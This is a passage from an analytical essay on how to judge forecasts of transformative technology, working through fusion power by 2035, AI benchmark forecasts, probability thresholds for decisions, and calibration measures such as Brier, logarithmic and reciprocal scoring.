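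Marcus did make one checkable forecast, that Mythos would score below 20%, and perhaps below 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how many real freelance projects an AI system completes at least as well as a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported in July that another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, had scored 15.8%. The best score was 2.5% when the test began less than a year earlier, though some of the gain came from better supporting software. The Center also found that these systems did no worse on projects that take people longer, so the pattern behind METR's graph doesn't hold for freelance work in general.

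Both results fit what Marcus had written. But by 10 November the top score had risen to 41.3%, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report. A newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, earned that score, so it doesn't contradict his forecast about Mythos, but it shows how quickly a reassuring number can go out of date. His point about reliability has held up better. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from her employer, the research group Epoch AI, and none, including Fable 5.2, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff.

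## What criteria would make these judgements less arbitrary?

To judge a forecast, a reader needs to know exactly what it claims, what it depends on and what would count against it. The forecast's tone and the forecaster's mood are weak evidence of whether it will come true. Forecasters often leave out the information readers need, so readers fill the gaps with their own assumptions. Six requirements would bring most of those assumptions into the open, although none can supply the right probability.

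| A forecaster should | This removes | This leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| State an event, a date and a probability | Disputes about what the forecast meant and whether it came true | Whether the stated event is the one people care about |
| List every breakthrough the forecast assumes | Steps that readers overlook because the story is good | How likely each step is, and what the list has missed |
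| Choose several reference classes before working out what they imply | Picking the comparison that gives the desired answer | Which classes are relevant, and how much weight each deserves |
| Compare the forecast with their related forecasts | Contradictions | Which of two conflicting forecasts to change |
| Say what would change their mind, and by how much | Explaining away whatever happens | Whether the same evidence should move anyone else |
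| Give reasons for "little will change" as well as for "much will change" | Treating one side as right by default | How strong each side's reasons are |

A precisely defined event can still differ from the one people want to know about. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Forecasters on the site Metaculus put a 96% chance on machines matching human intelligence before 2040, as measured by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the 96% on that definition, but they think the forecast is of little use to governments, because exam results don't even show whether AI will replace workers. A question about general intelligence would be closer to what people want to know, but people might never agree on whether machines had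 achieved it.

Forecasters should choose reference classes in advance because it is easy to try five and report only the one that suits them. The classes should also differ enough that their errors are independent. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares two popular rules for forecasting costs. One assumes that a technology's cost falls by a steady percentage every year, and the other that it falls by a steady percentage each time total production doubles. In the vast majority of cases, the two rules' forecasts were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount, so a forecaster gains little extra evidence when they agree.

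Checking related forecasts against each other can expose an error without new evidence. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that a fusion plant will sell power by 2035, but only a 20% chance that any fusion machine will produce more electricity than it uses by then. If a sale counts only when the plant has a surplus to sell, at least one figure must be wrong. The check doesn't show which one, and consistent forecasts can still be far from the truth.

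The last requirement in the table is the most contested. Narayanan and Kapoor call the burden of evidence "asymmetric" because people who cite high estimates of AI risk to justify restricting others must defend those estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore don't examine why forecasters might underestimate the risk. But a government that wants to ban something owes its citizens a strong case whatever the probability, and this is a separate matter from how likely the danger is. An estimate of 0.01% is as much a claim about the world as an estimate of 10%, and a reader needs reasons for either.

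### Extending a trend, with error bars

For technologies that already have a price, forecasters can replace some of this judgement with measurement. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, started from a general version of Moore's law, in which the cost of a technology falls by roughly the same percentage every year. They then added a random shock to each year's change in the logarithm of the cost, and the effects of these shocks last. If solar panels are unusually expensive one year, forecasters using the model start from the higher price and don't assume that it will return to the old trend line.

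"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" tested its cost-forecasting model on historical data. For each technology and each possible starting year, it estimated the trend from only the previous five yearly changes, forecast the cost up to 20 years ahead, and compared the forecast with the actual cost. This produced 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, polystyrene and Japanese beer.

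In the simplest version of the model, the average squared error of a forecast made *τ* years ahead from *m* past yearly changes is proportional to:

*τ + τ²/m*

The first term grows because the random shocks add up. The second comes from misjudging the trend, which adds the same error every year. A longer price history makes this error smaller. With five past changes, the sum is 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 100 for one twenty years ahead. The typical error is proportional to the square root of the sum, so it is about nine times as large at twenty years as at one. With 33 past changes, it is less than six times as large. The real errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because shocks in neighbouring years tended to be alike. Farmer and Lafond widened their error bars to account for this.

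Farmer and Lafond then used the model to forecast the price of solar modules, which was $0.82 per watt in 2013 and had been falling by about 10% a year. Their figures imply a central forecast of about $0.15 for 2030, with a 95% range from about $0.02 to $1.20. Even this wide range would have been useful to someone planning a power system in 2013, because the forecast implied only about a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Expert judgement has sometimes done badly on such questions. Farmer and Lafond report that forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

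Their test probably makes the method look somewhat more accurate than it is. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. They could do this because they had the whole record, but a forecaster in 1970 would not have known which technologies to drop. Some evidence also suggested that progress more than 11 years ahead was slower than the model predicted, although few price histories were long enough to test this.

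Sudden changes of trend are a bigger problem. Some occurred in the data, so the error bars allow for them, and Farmer and Lafond conclude that such breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. But these breaks were all in the prices of things people already made. A perfect forecast of the price of candles would not have helped anyone foresee the electric light. Nobody has sold electricity from fusion, so there is no price trend to extend, and the method can't be used to predict when the first sale will be.

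### Judging a scenario without a probability

When there is no price history and no good base rate, some researchers prefer to judge whether a scenario could happen rather than how likely it is. Wiek, Withycombe Keeler and colleagues (2013), in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, call a scenario sufficiently plausible if there is enough evidence to consider it "occurrable". They developed a set of indications for judging this and tried them on scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona.

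Evidence that a development could occur might be a past example, a current example elsewhere, or a successful pilot project. Suppose a scenario predicts that a desert city will recycle nearly all its water by 2050. The city's planners can look for another city that already does so and check whether it had similar industry and money. This is much easier to discuss than whether the scenario "feels" plausible. The planners still have to decide how similar the other city must be. Also, two developments might each be possible but not together.

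In *What's the worst case?* (2010), the philosopher Gregor Betz proposes a stricter test. He starts from the economist Frank Knight's distinction between certainty, risk and uncertainty. Under risk, we know the probabilities, while under uncertainty we know only what is possible. Betz argues that nobody can reliably give probabilities for some systems, such as the global climate, so scientists need careful methods for working out what is possible, including the worst case.

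Betz separates claims about the future that people have shown to be consistent with our background knowledge from those they have shown to conflict with it. The rest are "merely articulated", meaning that someone has stated them without anyone showing whether they fit that knowledge. Betz once struggled over which kinds governments should consider when making decisions, and now thinks they should consider all of them.

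Most disputed forecasts of transformative technology are merely articulated, meaning that nobody has shown them to be either possible or impossible. One example is Drexler's general-purpose assembler, a molecular machine that could build almost anything. Ribosomes show only that some molecular machines can build things. It is a mistake to conclude that such a claim is possible because nobody has refuted it, as an enthusiast might, or impossible because nobody has demonstrated it, as a sceptic might. In *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning* (2016), Betz warns against both neglecting relevant possibilities and putting numbers on uncertainty without good grounds.

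His sorting can't rank claims within a group. An investor choosing between two fusion designs, neither of which conflicts with anything we know, gets no help from it. Someone with a limited budget eventually has to judge which possibility is more likely, even if the estimate is only a rough range.

### Will a fusion plant sell electricity to a grid by 2035?

Fusion is a good test of these criteria because the companies building reactors have announced dates, and many experts doubt those dates. In 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers delivered to the pellet, but the lasers drew about a hundred times as much electricity as the fusion released. No other machine had reached even this kind of net energy by August 2026, according to *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), a post on the Commonwealth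 Fusion Systems blog.

Commonwealth hopes to be next with SPARC, a machine in Massachusetts that confines hot gas with magnets. The company's chief executive said in August that SPARC was about 80% complete, as Trabish (2026) reported in *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*. Commonwealth plans to start SPARC in late 2027 and then build a 400-megawatt power plant in Virginia, according to CNN's *This company says nuclear fusion could finally power the grid and soon*.

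A rival, Helion, is already building a plant in Washington State to supply Microsoft. In February it announced that its prototype had heated gas to 150 million degrees Celsius and produced measurable fusion, according to OKdiario's *Hasta 175 millones de dólares para fabricar chips en casa*. In September, Neuhauser (2026) reported in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* that Helion was hedging on when it would sell electricity. But when it won federal funding the next month, it was still aiming for 2028, according to UA.News' *Helion receives $175M for semiconductors and $50M in investment*.

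A forecast is easier to judge if it defines the event and its date precisely. A forecast that fusion will "sell electricity by 2035" could be met by a single paid burst from a machine that uses more power than it makes. A usable version is that by 31 December 2035 a fusion plant somewhere in the world will have sold electricity to a public grid over 30 days, sending out more than it took in. Dates can be vague too. *Nuclear Fusion Industry Raises Nearly $4.5 Billion in 2026*, published by Tomorrow's World Today, reports that 71% of companies expect to deliver commercial electricity "by the 2030s", which could mean 2030 or 2039.

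**The breakthroughs.** The plant has to get enough energy from the reaction to replace what it puts in, run its own equipment and still have some left. According to Tomorrow's World Today, companies also have to develop materials that withstand bombardment by neutrons and find a way to produce their own tritium, the scarce form of hydrogen that many designs use as fuel. The companies think a working plant will cost $2.7 billion on average, but the industry's 56 companies have raised an average of only about $250 million each. Listing these obstacles also shows which ones matter for this forecast. A plant that needs to run for only a month could perhaps buy its tritium and use parts that would wear out within a few years.

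Suppose we choose three reference classes in advance: earlier promises of fusion power, the early history of nuclear fission, and recent nuclear construction.

- No company has ever sold electricity from fusion, so the record of promises is all failures. But many of the current companies' dates haven't passed yet.
- Fission took 12 years to get from the first reactor in 1942 to a small Soviet plant on a public grid in 1954, and 14 years to get to the first commercial plant in 1956. If we start counting fusion's progress from 2022, the same intervals end in 2034 and 2036, on either side of the deadline. If we start from SPARC's planned opening in 2027, they end in 2039 and 2041.
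- When Farmer and Lafond wrote their paper, the Hinkley Point C reactor in England was due to open in 2023. Its builders are still at work. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) applied to connect its Virginia plant to the grid in April, and says that it can take four to six years to get from the start of the grid operator's studies to generating electricity. That would mean power between 2030 and 2032, with about four to six years to spare.

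The forecast is merely articulated by Betz's test, because nothing we know rules it out but nobody has shown that a complete fusion plant can produce a surplus of electricity for a month. If we instead test whether each part could occur, the grid connection and the sale are routine, net energy from the reaction has one precedent in a laboratory, and a month of surplus electricity has no precedent.

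**The probabilities**

Two hypothetical forecasters, Maya and Tom, accept every fact given so far. Like Carlsmith, they break the forecast into conditional steps.

| | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC produces net fusion energy by the end of 2029 | 80% | 60% |
| Commonwealth then builds and connects its Virginia plant in time | 50% | 20% |
| That plant meets the 30-day standard before the deadline | 50% | 25% |
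| All three | 20% | 3% |
| If Commonwealth fails, someone else meets the standard in time | 15% | 3% |
| Total | 32% | 6% |

Each should then check these figures against their other beliefs. For example, if Maya thinks Helion has a 20% chance of meeting the standard even if Commonwealth fails, her 15% for everyone other than Commonwealth is too low.

To see who is right, Maya and Tom would do better to watch when construction starts in Virginia and how far it falls behind schedule than to rely on SPARC's result. If SPARC produces net energy by the end of 2029, Maya should move to about 36% and Tom to about 8%. If it doesn't, they should move to 15% and 3%. Success would leave them 28 points apart, compared with 26 now, because most of their disagreement is about what happens afterwards.

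Both Tom and Maya have to justify their forecasts. Tom gives a 94% chance that nobody will succeed, and he can't defend that just by repeating the old joke that fusion is always thirty years away. He might argue that new kinds of nuclear plant usually open years late and break down often at first. Maya then has to explain why Commonwealth's plant would be different, perhaps by answering that its machines are relatively small and that the company is applying to connect to the grid years in advance.

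The criteria have narrowed their disagreement to whether a private company's first fusion plant will be built more like Hinkley Point or more like an ordinary power station of its size. Commonwealth published five peer-reviewed papers on its plant's physics in June, as Proctor (2026) reported in *CFS Publishes Papers Validating Physics of ARC Fusion Power Plant*, but even if every calculation in them is right, they can't show how long it will take to pour the concrete and get the permits. Two careful people could therefore still arrive at 32% and 6%.

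### How probable is probable enough?

Tom might call the fusion forecast unrealistic at 6%, but someone else might think 6% is plenty. The philosopher Isaac Levi offered a very low threshold in *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980). He counts a claim as a serious possibility for someone if it is consistent with everything that person takes to be settled. Serious possibility has no degrees, and the person's probabilities express how likely each serious possibility is. Curry (2019), a climate scientist, notes that Betz uses "possibility" in the same sense.

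By Levi's standard, a fusion sale by 2035 is a serious possibility for both Maya and Tom. So is an alien landing next year, unless they take it as settled that there will be none. The standard is useful because it keeps people from ruling something out merely for sounding silly, but they still have to decide which of the many serious possibilities deserve any time or money.

That decision depends on the consequences of being wrong. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, given how serious a mistake would be. For example, we should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. These higher stakes don't change how likely the drug is to be safe.

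For example, suppose a regulator can write safety rules for fusion plants now for $5 million. If a plant is ready and there are no rules, the delay will cost $100 million. Writing the rules now is worthwhile if the chance of a plant is above 5% ($5 million divided by $100 million).

An electricity company faces a different choice. If it relies on the fusion plant and the plant fails, it will lose $1 billion, and if it builds a gas plant and the fusion plant works, it will waste $100 million. If *p* is the chance that the fusion plant works, relying on it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × $1 billion, and building the gas plant has an expected cost of *p* × $100 million. Relying on fusion is cheaper only if *p* is above 10/11, or about 91%.

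With these invented costs, the regulator should write the rules and the electricity company should build the gas plant, whether Maya or Tom is right about the probability. Their disagreement would matter to an investor who needs at least a 20% chance of success. A doctoral researcher whose emails Marcus quoted on his blog recommends working out such thresholds before estimating the risk from AI, since people want the estimate mainly to decide what to do.

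Reporting a probability doesn't always separate facts neatly from values. Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability and let others decide what to do. Heather Douglas pointed out in 2000 that the consequences of error can matter before anyone has a probability to report. For example, pathologists who examined the same rat liver slides from a study of the pollutant dioxin disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Someone has to decide whether to count the doubtful slides as cancer, which risks needless regulation, or as healthy, which risks missing a poison.

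Forecasters make similar choices, such as whether to count fusion's progress from 2022 or from SPARC's opening. They can report the result for each option, so readers with different stakes can choose between them. But high stakes are never a reason to think an event is more likely. If Tom learned that fusion would save a million lives, he might want to spend more on it, but he should leave his forecast at 6%.

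If the stakes are unlimited, the threshold falls to zero, and any possible danger seems to require action. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an eternal reward justifies believing in God. One answer is to ignore dangers below a minimum probability. Nobody can tell whether the chance of an unprecedented disaster is one in a million or one in a billion, and a drastic measure against it might itself have a one-in-a-million chance of causing another. British emergency planners set such a minimum at about 1 in 100,000 a year, though they could reasonably have chosen a figure several times higher or lower.

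### Do these criteria rule out real breaks with the past?

People who expect a great change may object that the criteria favour the status quo. Base rates and price trends come from the past, and Nordmann wants people to settle disputes about the future by turning them into claims about present trends. A forecaster who followed that advice in 1933 would have found no trend pointing to atomic bombs twelve years later.

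To meet the criteria, forecasters need only say which breaks they expect. In September 1933, soon after Rutherford dismissed atomic power, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a way it might work. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off more. He didn't know of any such element, so in Betz's terms the idea was merely articulated, and any probability he gave it would have been little more than a guess. But he had named the missing breakthrough, so when physicists discovered fission in uranium, he knew to look for extra neutrons, and he and others found them in 1939. A forecaster who had written down Szilard's condition could have sharply raised their estimate of the chance of atomic power that year.

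This works only for breaks that somebody has thought of. Forecasters can leave some probability for routes they haven't listed, as Carlsmith did when he treated the product of his probabilities as a lower bound, but they have little basis for deciding how much. It also helps to keep searching for ideas separate from judging them. Urueña distinguishes between using plausibility to limit which scenarios people consider and using it to help them anticipate new ones. A group could collect strange scenarios without asking for probabilities and apply the six requirements only when someone wants to act on one.

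### Are the numbers falsely precise?

Narayanan and Kapoor object that any probability is misleading for some events. They say there are only three ways to justify one to a sceptic. The first is to count similar past cases, but no past event is much like human extinction caused by AI. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory, as astronomers do when they use thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones occur, but nobody has such a theory of technology and politics. The third is personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a good record on ordinary questions is evidence of skill in forecasting extinction from AI.

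A bare number doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. *Possibilistic forecast verification* (2026) contrasts a statistician who gives a coin even odds after a hundred flips with a pundit who gives even odds for a match between two obscure teams that have never met. This is a reason to report a range and its basis along with the number, much as British intelligence analysts do. For example, a forecaster can avoid claiming precision by saying "between 1% and 20%, mostly guesswork."

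The problem also remains when people refuse to give numbers. A government that ignores a danger is acting as if its probability were below some threshold, and nobody can criticise that threshold if it isn't stated. Narayanan and Kapoor use a numerical threshold themselves. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They reply that they would want a figure about a thousand times lower, roughly 0.015%, before calling that optimism.

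Their objection is strongest when the decision depends on where in the range the truth lies. Maya's and Tom's forecasts are far apart, but both are above the regulator's threshold and below the electricity company's, so the difference doesn't affect either decision. But a government might ban some research if the risk of extinction from AI were 12% and do almost nothing if it were 0.01%, and it has no way to determine which figure is closer. Narayanan and Kapoor do support forecasts of nearer milestones, such as AI's effects on jobs, because forecasters can build up a record on these. For the risk of extinction, they want policies that fit a range of estimates and would do some good even if the danger were negligible.

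*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) develops this position. It forecasts that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, and advises governments to concentrate on resilience, meaning the ability to withstand many kinds of harm. The forecast would be easier to check if it named an event and a date. The policy advice also has a gap, which a reader pointed out in a comment on the 2024 essay. If nobody knows how large the risk is, governments should also ask whether their policies would be good enough if it turned out to be high.

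## How is calibration measured, and how long a record does it need?

To find out whether someone's probabilities are any good, we have to compare many of their forecasts with what happened. A single result can't prove Maya's 32% or Tom's 6% wrong, because both forecasts allow for a fusion plant selling electricity to a grid for 30 days by the end of 2035, and for no plant doing so.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) gives an example from 85 rain forecasts. When the forecast chance of rain was 80% or more, it rained only about half the time, so those forecasts were overconfident.

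A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still know almost nothing. Suppose Ruth gives a 50% chance to each of 100 events, and half of them happen. Sam gives 90% to 50 of the same events and 10% to the rest, and 45 of the first group and 5 of the second happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Sam's forecasts help anyone decide which events to prepare for. He has better discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't.

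### Two ways to score a forecast

The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. For each forecast, we take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and square it. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. Ruth's gap is always 0.5, which gives her a score of 0.25. Sam's gap is 0.1 nine times out of ten and 0.9 the other time, so his score is:

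*0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09*

Brier's own version also counted the probability that the event would not happen, which doubles every score.

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Ruth scores 0.69 and Sam about 0.33, and again lower is better. The logarithmic and Brier scores differ most for extreme forecasts. If an event happens after one person gave it a 1% chance and another gave it one in a million, their Brier scores are almost the same (0.98 and 1.00), but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 13.8. The logarithmic score is therefore better at separating people who disagree about very small probabilities, but anyone who gives 0% to something that happens gets an infinitely bad score.

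### Why honesty gives the best expected score

Brier worried that forecasters would study the scoring system instead of the weather and then say something they didn't believe, so he wanted a score that gave them no reason to. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if no other forecast has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one.

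Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test. Suppose we average the gaps without squaring them, and a forecaster thinks rain has a 70% chance. If she says 70%, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42. If she says 100%, it is 0.3, so she does best by claiming to be certain. With squared gaps, her expected penalty is 0.21 if she says 70% and 0.3 if she says 100%.

The same holds for any credence. If a forecaster's credence is *q* and she states *p*, her expected Brier score is:

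*q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²*

She can't change the first term by changing her forecast. The second is what she expects to lose by misstating her credence, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*. The logarithmic score is strictly proper too. Under that rule, her expected loss from misstating her credence is:

*q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))*

This reasoning assumes that forecasters want the best average score. If only the winner of a contest gets a prize, a forecaster may do better by exaggerating, since extreme forecasts make her more likely to finish first, though also more likely to finish last. Contestants also have a reason to keep useful information from their rivals.

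### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split a Brier score into three parts. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation. We first group a person's forecasts by stated probability. Group *k* contains *n* of the *N* forecasts, all with the stated probability *p*, and the events in it happened with frequency *f*. Across all the groups, events happened with frequency *b*. Then:

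*Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty*

- Miscalibration is the sum over all groups of *(n/N)(f − p)²*. Murphy's name for it is "reliability", although a larger value is worse.
- Discrimination, which he called "resolution", is the sum over all groups of *(n/N)(f − b)²*.
- Uncertainty is *b(1 − b)*, which depends only on how common the events were.

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
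|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth: always says 50%, and half the events happen | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sam: says 90% or 10%, and is right nine times in ten | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| An overconfident Sam: says 99% or 1%, and is right nine times in ten | 0.0081 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.0981 |
| Someone who always says 5% about events that happen 5% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |

The overconfident version of Sam still scores much better than Ruth, who is perfectly calibrated. The last forecaster knows only a base rate but scores better than either version of Sam, because it is easy to score well on rare events. This is why Gneiting and Raftery say scores can be compared directly only if they come from exactly the same set of questions.

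Meteorologists partly correct for easy questions with skill scores, which measure improvement over a simple reference forecast, such as the base rate. Sam's skill score is 1 − 0.09/0.25, or 64%, while Ruth and the last forecaster both get zero. But skill scores are generally not proper, even when the underlying score is. Murphy found that for the Brier skill score, the benefit of dishonesty becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

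### Why rare events defeat short records

In 1884 J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 tornado forecasts, of which 96.6% were correct. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts that two months later G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time, because tornadoes had occurred on only 51 of those occasions.

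Finley's forecasts were still informative. Tornadoes occurred on 28% of the occasions when he predicted them and on less than 1% of the others. Had he given those frequencies as his probabilities, his Brier score would have been 0.0153, compared with 0.0182 for someone who always said 0%. He could only have known the exact frequencies afterwards, but the example shows that a proper score can detect knowledge that doesn't show up in a count of correct answers.

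A proper score still needs many forecasts to reliably distinguish a calibrated forecaster from a miscalibrated one. Suppose that events of some kind happen 5% of the time, and that one forecaster always says 5% while another always says 1%. The second forecaster's error adds only (0.01 − 0.05)², or 0.0016, to the expected Brier score, raising it from 0.0475 to 0.0491.

Chance can easily hide such a small difference. The 1% forecaster scores better by 0.0024 each time the event doesn't happen, and the 5% forecaster scores better by 0.0776 each time it does. One event therefore outweighs about 32 questions on which nothing happened. But there is a 51% chance that nothing happens in a run of 13 questions, and the 1% forecaster then has the better record despite being the worse forecaster.

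We can use Bayes' rule to work out how many questions we need. Each time the event happens, the odds that the 5% forecaster is the one with the right probability are multiplied by 5, and each time it doesn't, by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. Because these ratios multiply, their logarithms add, so we can average them per question:

*0.05 × ln 5 + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.99) ≈ 0.0413*

This is also the 5% forecaster's expected advantage in logarithmic score. For the evidence to favour that forecaster by 20 to 1, the logarithms have to add up to ln 20, or about 3.0. Dividing ln 20 by the expected advantage per question, using unrounded figures, gives 72.6, so we should expect to need about 73 independent questions.

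Even with 73 questions, the evidence has only about a 50% chance of reaching 20 to 1, because that requires at least four of the events to happen. There is also an 11% chance that at most one happens, in which case the evidence favours the wrong forecaster.

Rarer events need longer records. If the true frequency is 0.5%, we need about 740 questions to favour a forecaster who says 0.5% over one who says 0.1% by 20 to 1. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. If 3% were right, we would need about 83 independent questions with the same two forecasts to favour the experts by 20 to 1, but extinction by 2100 is only one question.

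### A catastrophe with a 2% chance each year

A short record can also make a complacent forecaster look excellent. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere imagines a world in which a large catastrophe, such as a pandemic, has a 2% chance. If that is the chance each year, the first one would take 50 years on average to arrive. Until then, people who correctly say 2% will have a worse record than people who say almost 0%.

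If the risk of a catastrophe is 2% a year, the chance that twenty years pass without one is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. Suppose they do, and one forecaster said 2% every year while another said 0.1%. Their Brier scores are 0.0004 and 0.000001, so the second forecaster's looks 400 times better. Under Bayes' rule, however, the twenty quiet years shift the odds towards the second forecaster by a factor of only about 1.5, because both forecasters expected most years to be quiet.

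If a catastrophe then happens in the fiftieth year, the Brier scores for the whole period are almost identical, at 0.0196 and 0.0200, but the evidence now favours the forecaster who said 2% by about 8 to 1. The Brier score can therefore mislead someone choosing between the two. The logarithmic score is a better guide because it measures how probable each forecaster's figures made the whole record.

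### Other ways a record can mislead

The 73 questions have to be independent, but forecasts about one technology often succeed or fail together. A shortage of a particular magnet, for example, could delay every fusion company at once. If each pair of results has a correlation of 0.1, the average of 73 results is only as reliable as the average of about 9 independent ones, and adding more questions can't raise that figure above 10. The alternative of waiting for each result before asking the next question would take 1,460 years for 73 twenty-year forecasts.

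Forecasters who pick their own questions can improve their score by choosing easy ones. Suppose someone answers 90 questions about events that happen 1% of the time, and correctly says 1% for each. The same person says 90% for each of ten hard questions, and only half of those events happen. The overall Brier score is about 0.05, but on the hard questions it is 0.41, much worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%.

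Easy questions can also hide a failure to foresee new technology. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 100 events, of which 90 are routine and ten are technological breakthroughs. If all the breakthroughs happen and none of the routine events do, the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated, because exactly 10% of the events happened, despite having badly underestimated every breakthrough. Scoring the technology questions separately would reveal the problem, but it would leave a much smaller sample.

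Two forecasters can't compare scores if a question is worded so vaguely that they disagree about what happened. Sempere reports that a colleague knows of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI". Even a question about how much computing a dollar buys is ambiguous, because people count calculations in different ways. The price can also be unclear, for example when a chip maker invests in a company that spends the money on its chips. Sempere suggests combining several overlapping questions into an index, so that the result depends less on any one definition. But overlapping questions are strongly correlated, so a forecaster who does well on ten of them may have shown little more skill than one who does well on a single question.

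A government that believes a forecast that disaster is likely may prevent the disaster, and the forecaster then gets a bad score. We could instead ask for the chance of disaster if nobody acts, but we can't resolve that question once somebody has acted.

### Scoring forecasts that won't resolve in time

A chain of forecasts can give an earlier score on distant questions. One group predicts what probability another group will give a distant event next year, and the organisers can score that prediction once the second group answers. Sempere warns that such chains are indirect and take a lot of work to run. Each group can also score well by anticipating the next group's mistakes, which might not be discovered until the event itself.

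Reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used, gives a result sooner. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) recommends recruiting forecasters with strong records, dividing them into independent groups, and rewarding each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the basic idea that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

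Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other could converge on more than one answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can say zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three agree. If everyone expects the others to say zero, nobody gains by saying anything else. But suppose everyone knows that at least one of them will do the modelling, and that anyone who does it will expect the others' modelling to give the same answer. Then the only stable outcome is for all three to do it.

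Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online in June 2021. Participants made forecasts less than a month ahead on ten questions, covering topics such as oil prices, COVID-19 cases and the temperature in Sydney. The researchers randomly offered each participant one of three kinds of $100 prize, awarded for accuracy, for matching a panel of superforecasters, or by lottery.

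On the main measure of error, people who tried to match the panel did about as well as those rewarded for accuracy. Their standardised medians were −0.52 and −0.53 (lower is better), compared with −0.34 for the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the matching group did slightly but significantly worse than the accuracy group (p = 0.03).

This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can make people try harder on short-range questions, but much weaker evidence about distant ones. The superforecasters in the experiment were competing for accuracy prizes based on real outcomes, so people who tried to match them were aiming at forecasts tied to those outcomes. For a question about 2100, both groups can only try to match each other.

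In a second study, two teams of a dozen forecasters with strong records estimated in August 2020 how many American lives each of 13 COVID-19 policies would save that year. The teams worked separately but ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Some of their rankings fit later research, such as the low value they gave to banning gatherings of more than 50 people, but several later studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy.

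The study also included questions that did resolve. Assuming no sudden change of policy, the forecasters' median was 280,000 American deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The official counts were almost 379,000 for 2020 and almost 317,000 for the first nine months of 2021. So forecasters who agree with each other can all be too optimistic.

### Does reciprocal scoring reward guessing the consensus?

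Scoring forecasters on how close they come to another group's median can lead them to misreport their beliefs. Suppose Maya believes fusion has a 32% chance but expects the other group's median to be 10%. If her penalty is the squared distance from that median, she expects a penalty of about 0.05 for saying 32% and almost none for saying 10%. After the COVID-19 study, 7 of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, although the difference averaged only 15%.

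Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with good records have little reason to expect bias from each other. They also consider a forecaster who has found useful evidence that others may have missed, such as an untranslated article. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%, so it makes sense to use the evidence. But whoever finds it must also persuade enough teammates to move the median, which is easy with a clear fact but much harder with an unfamiliar argument about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

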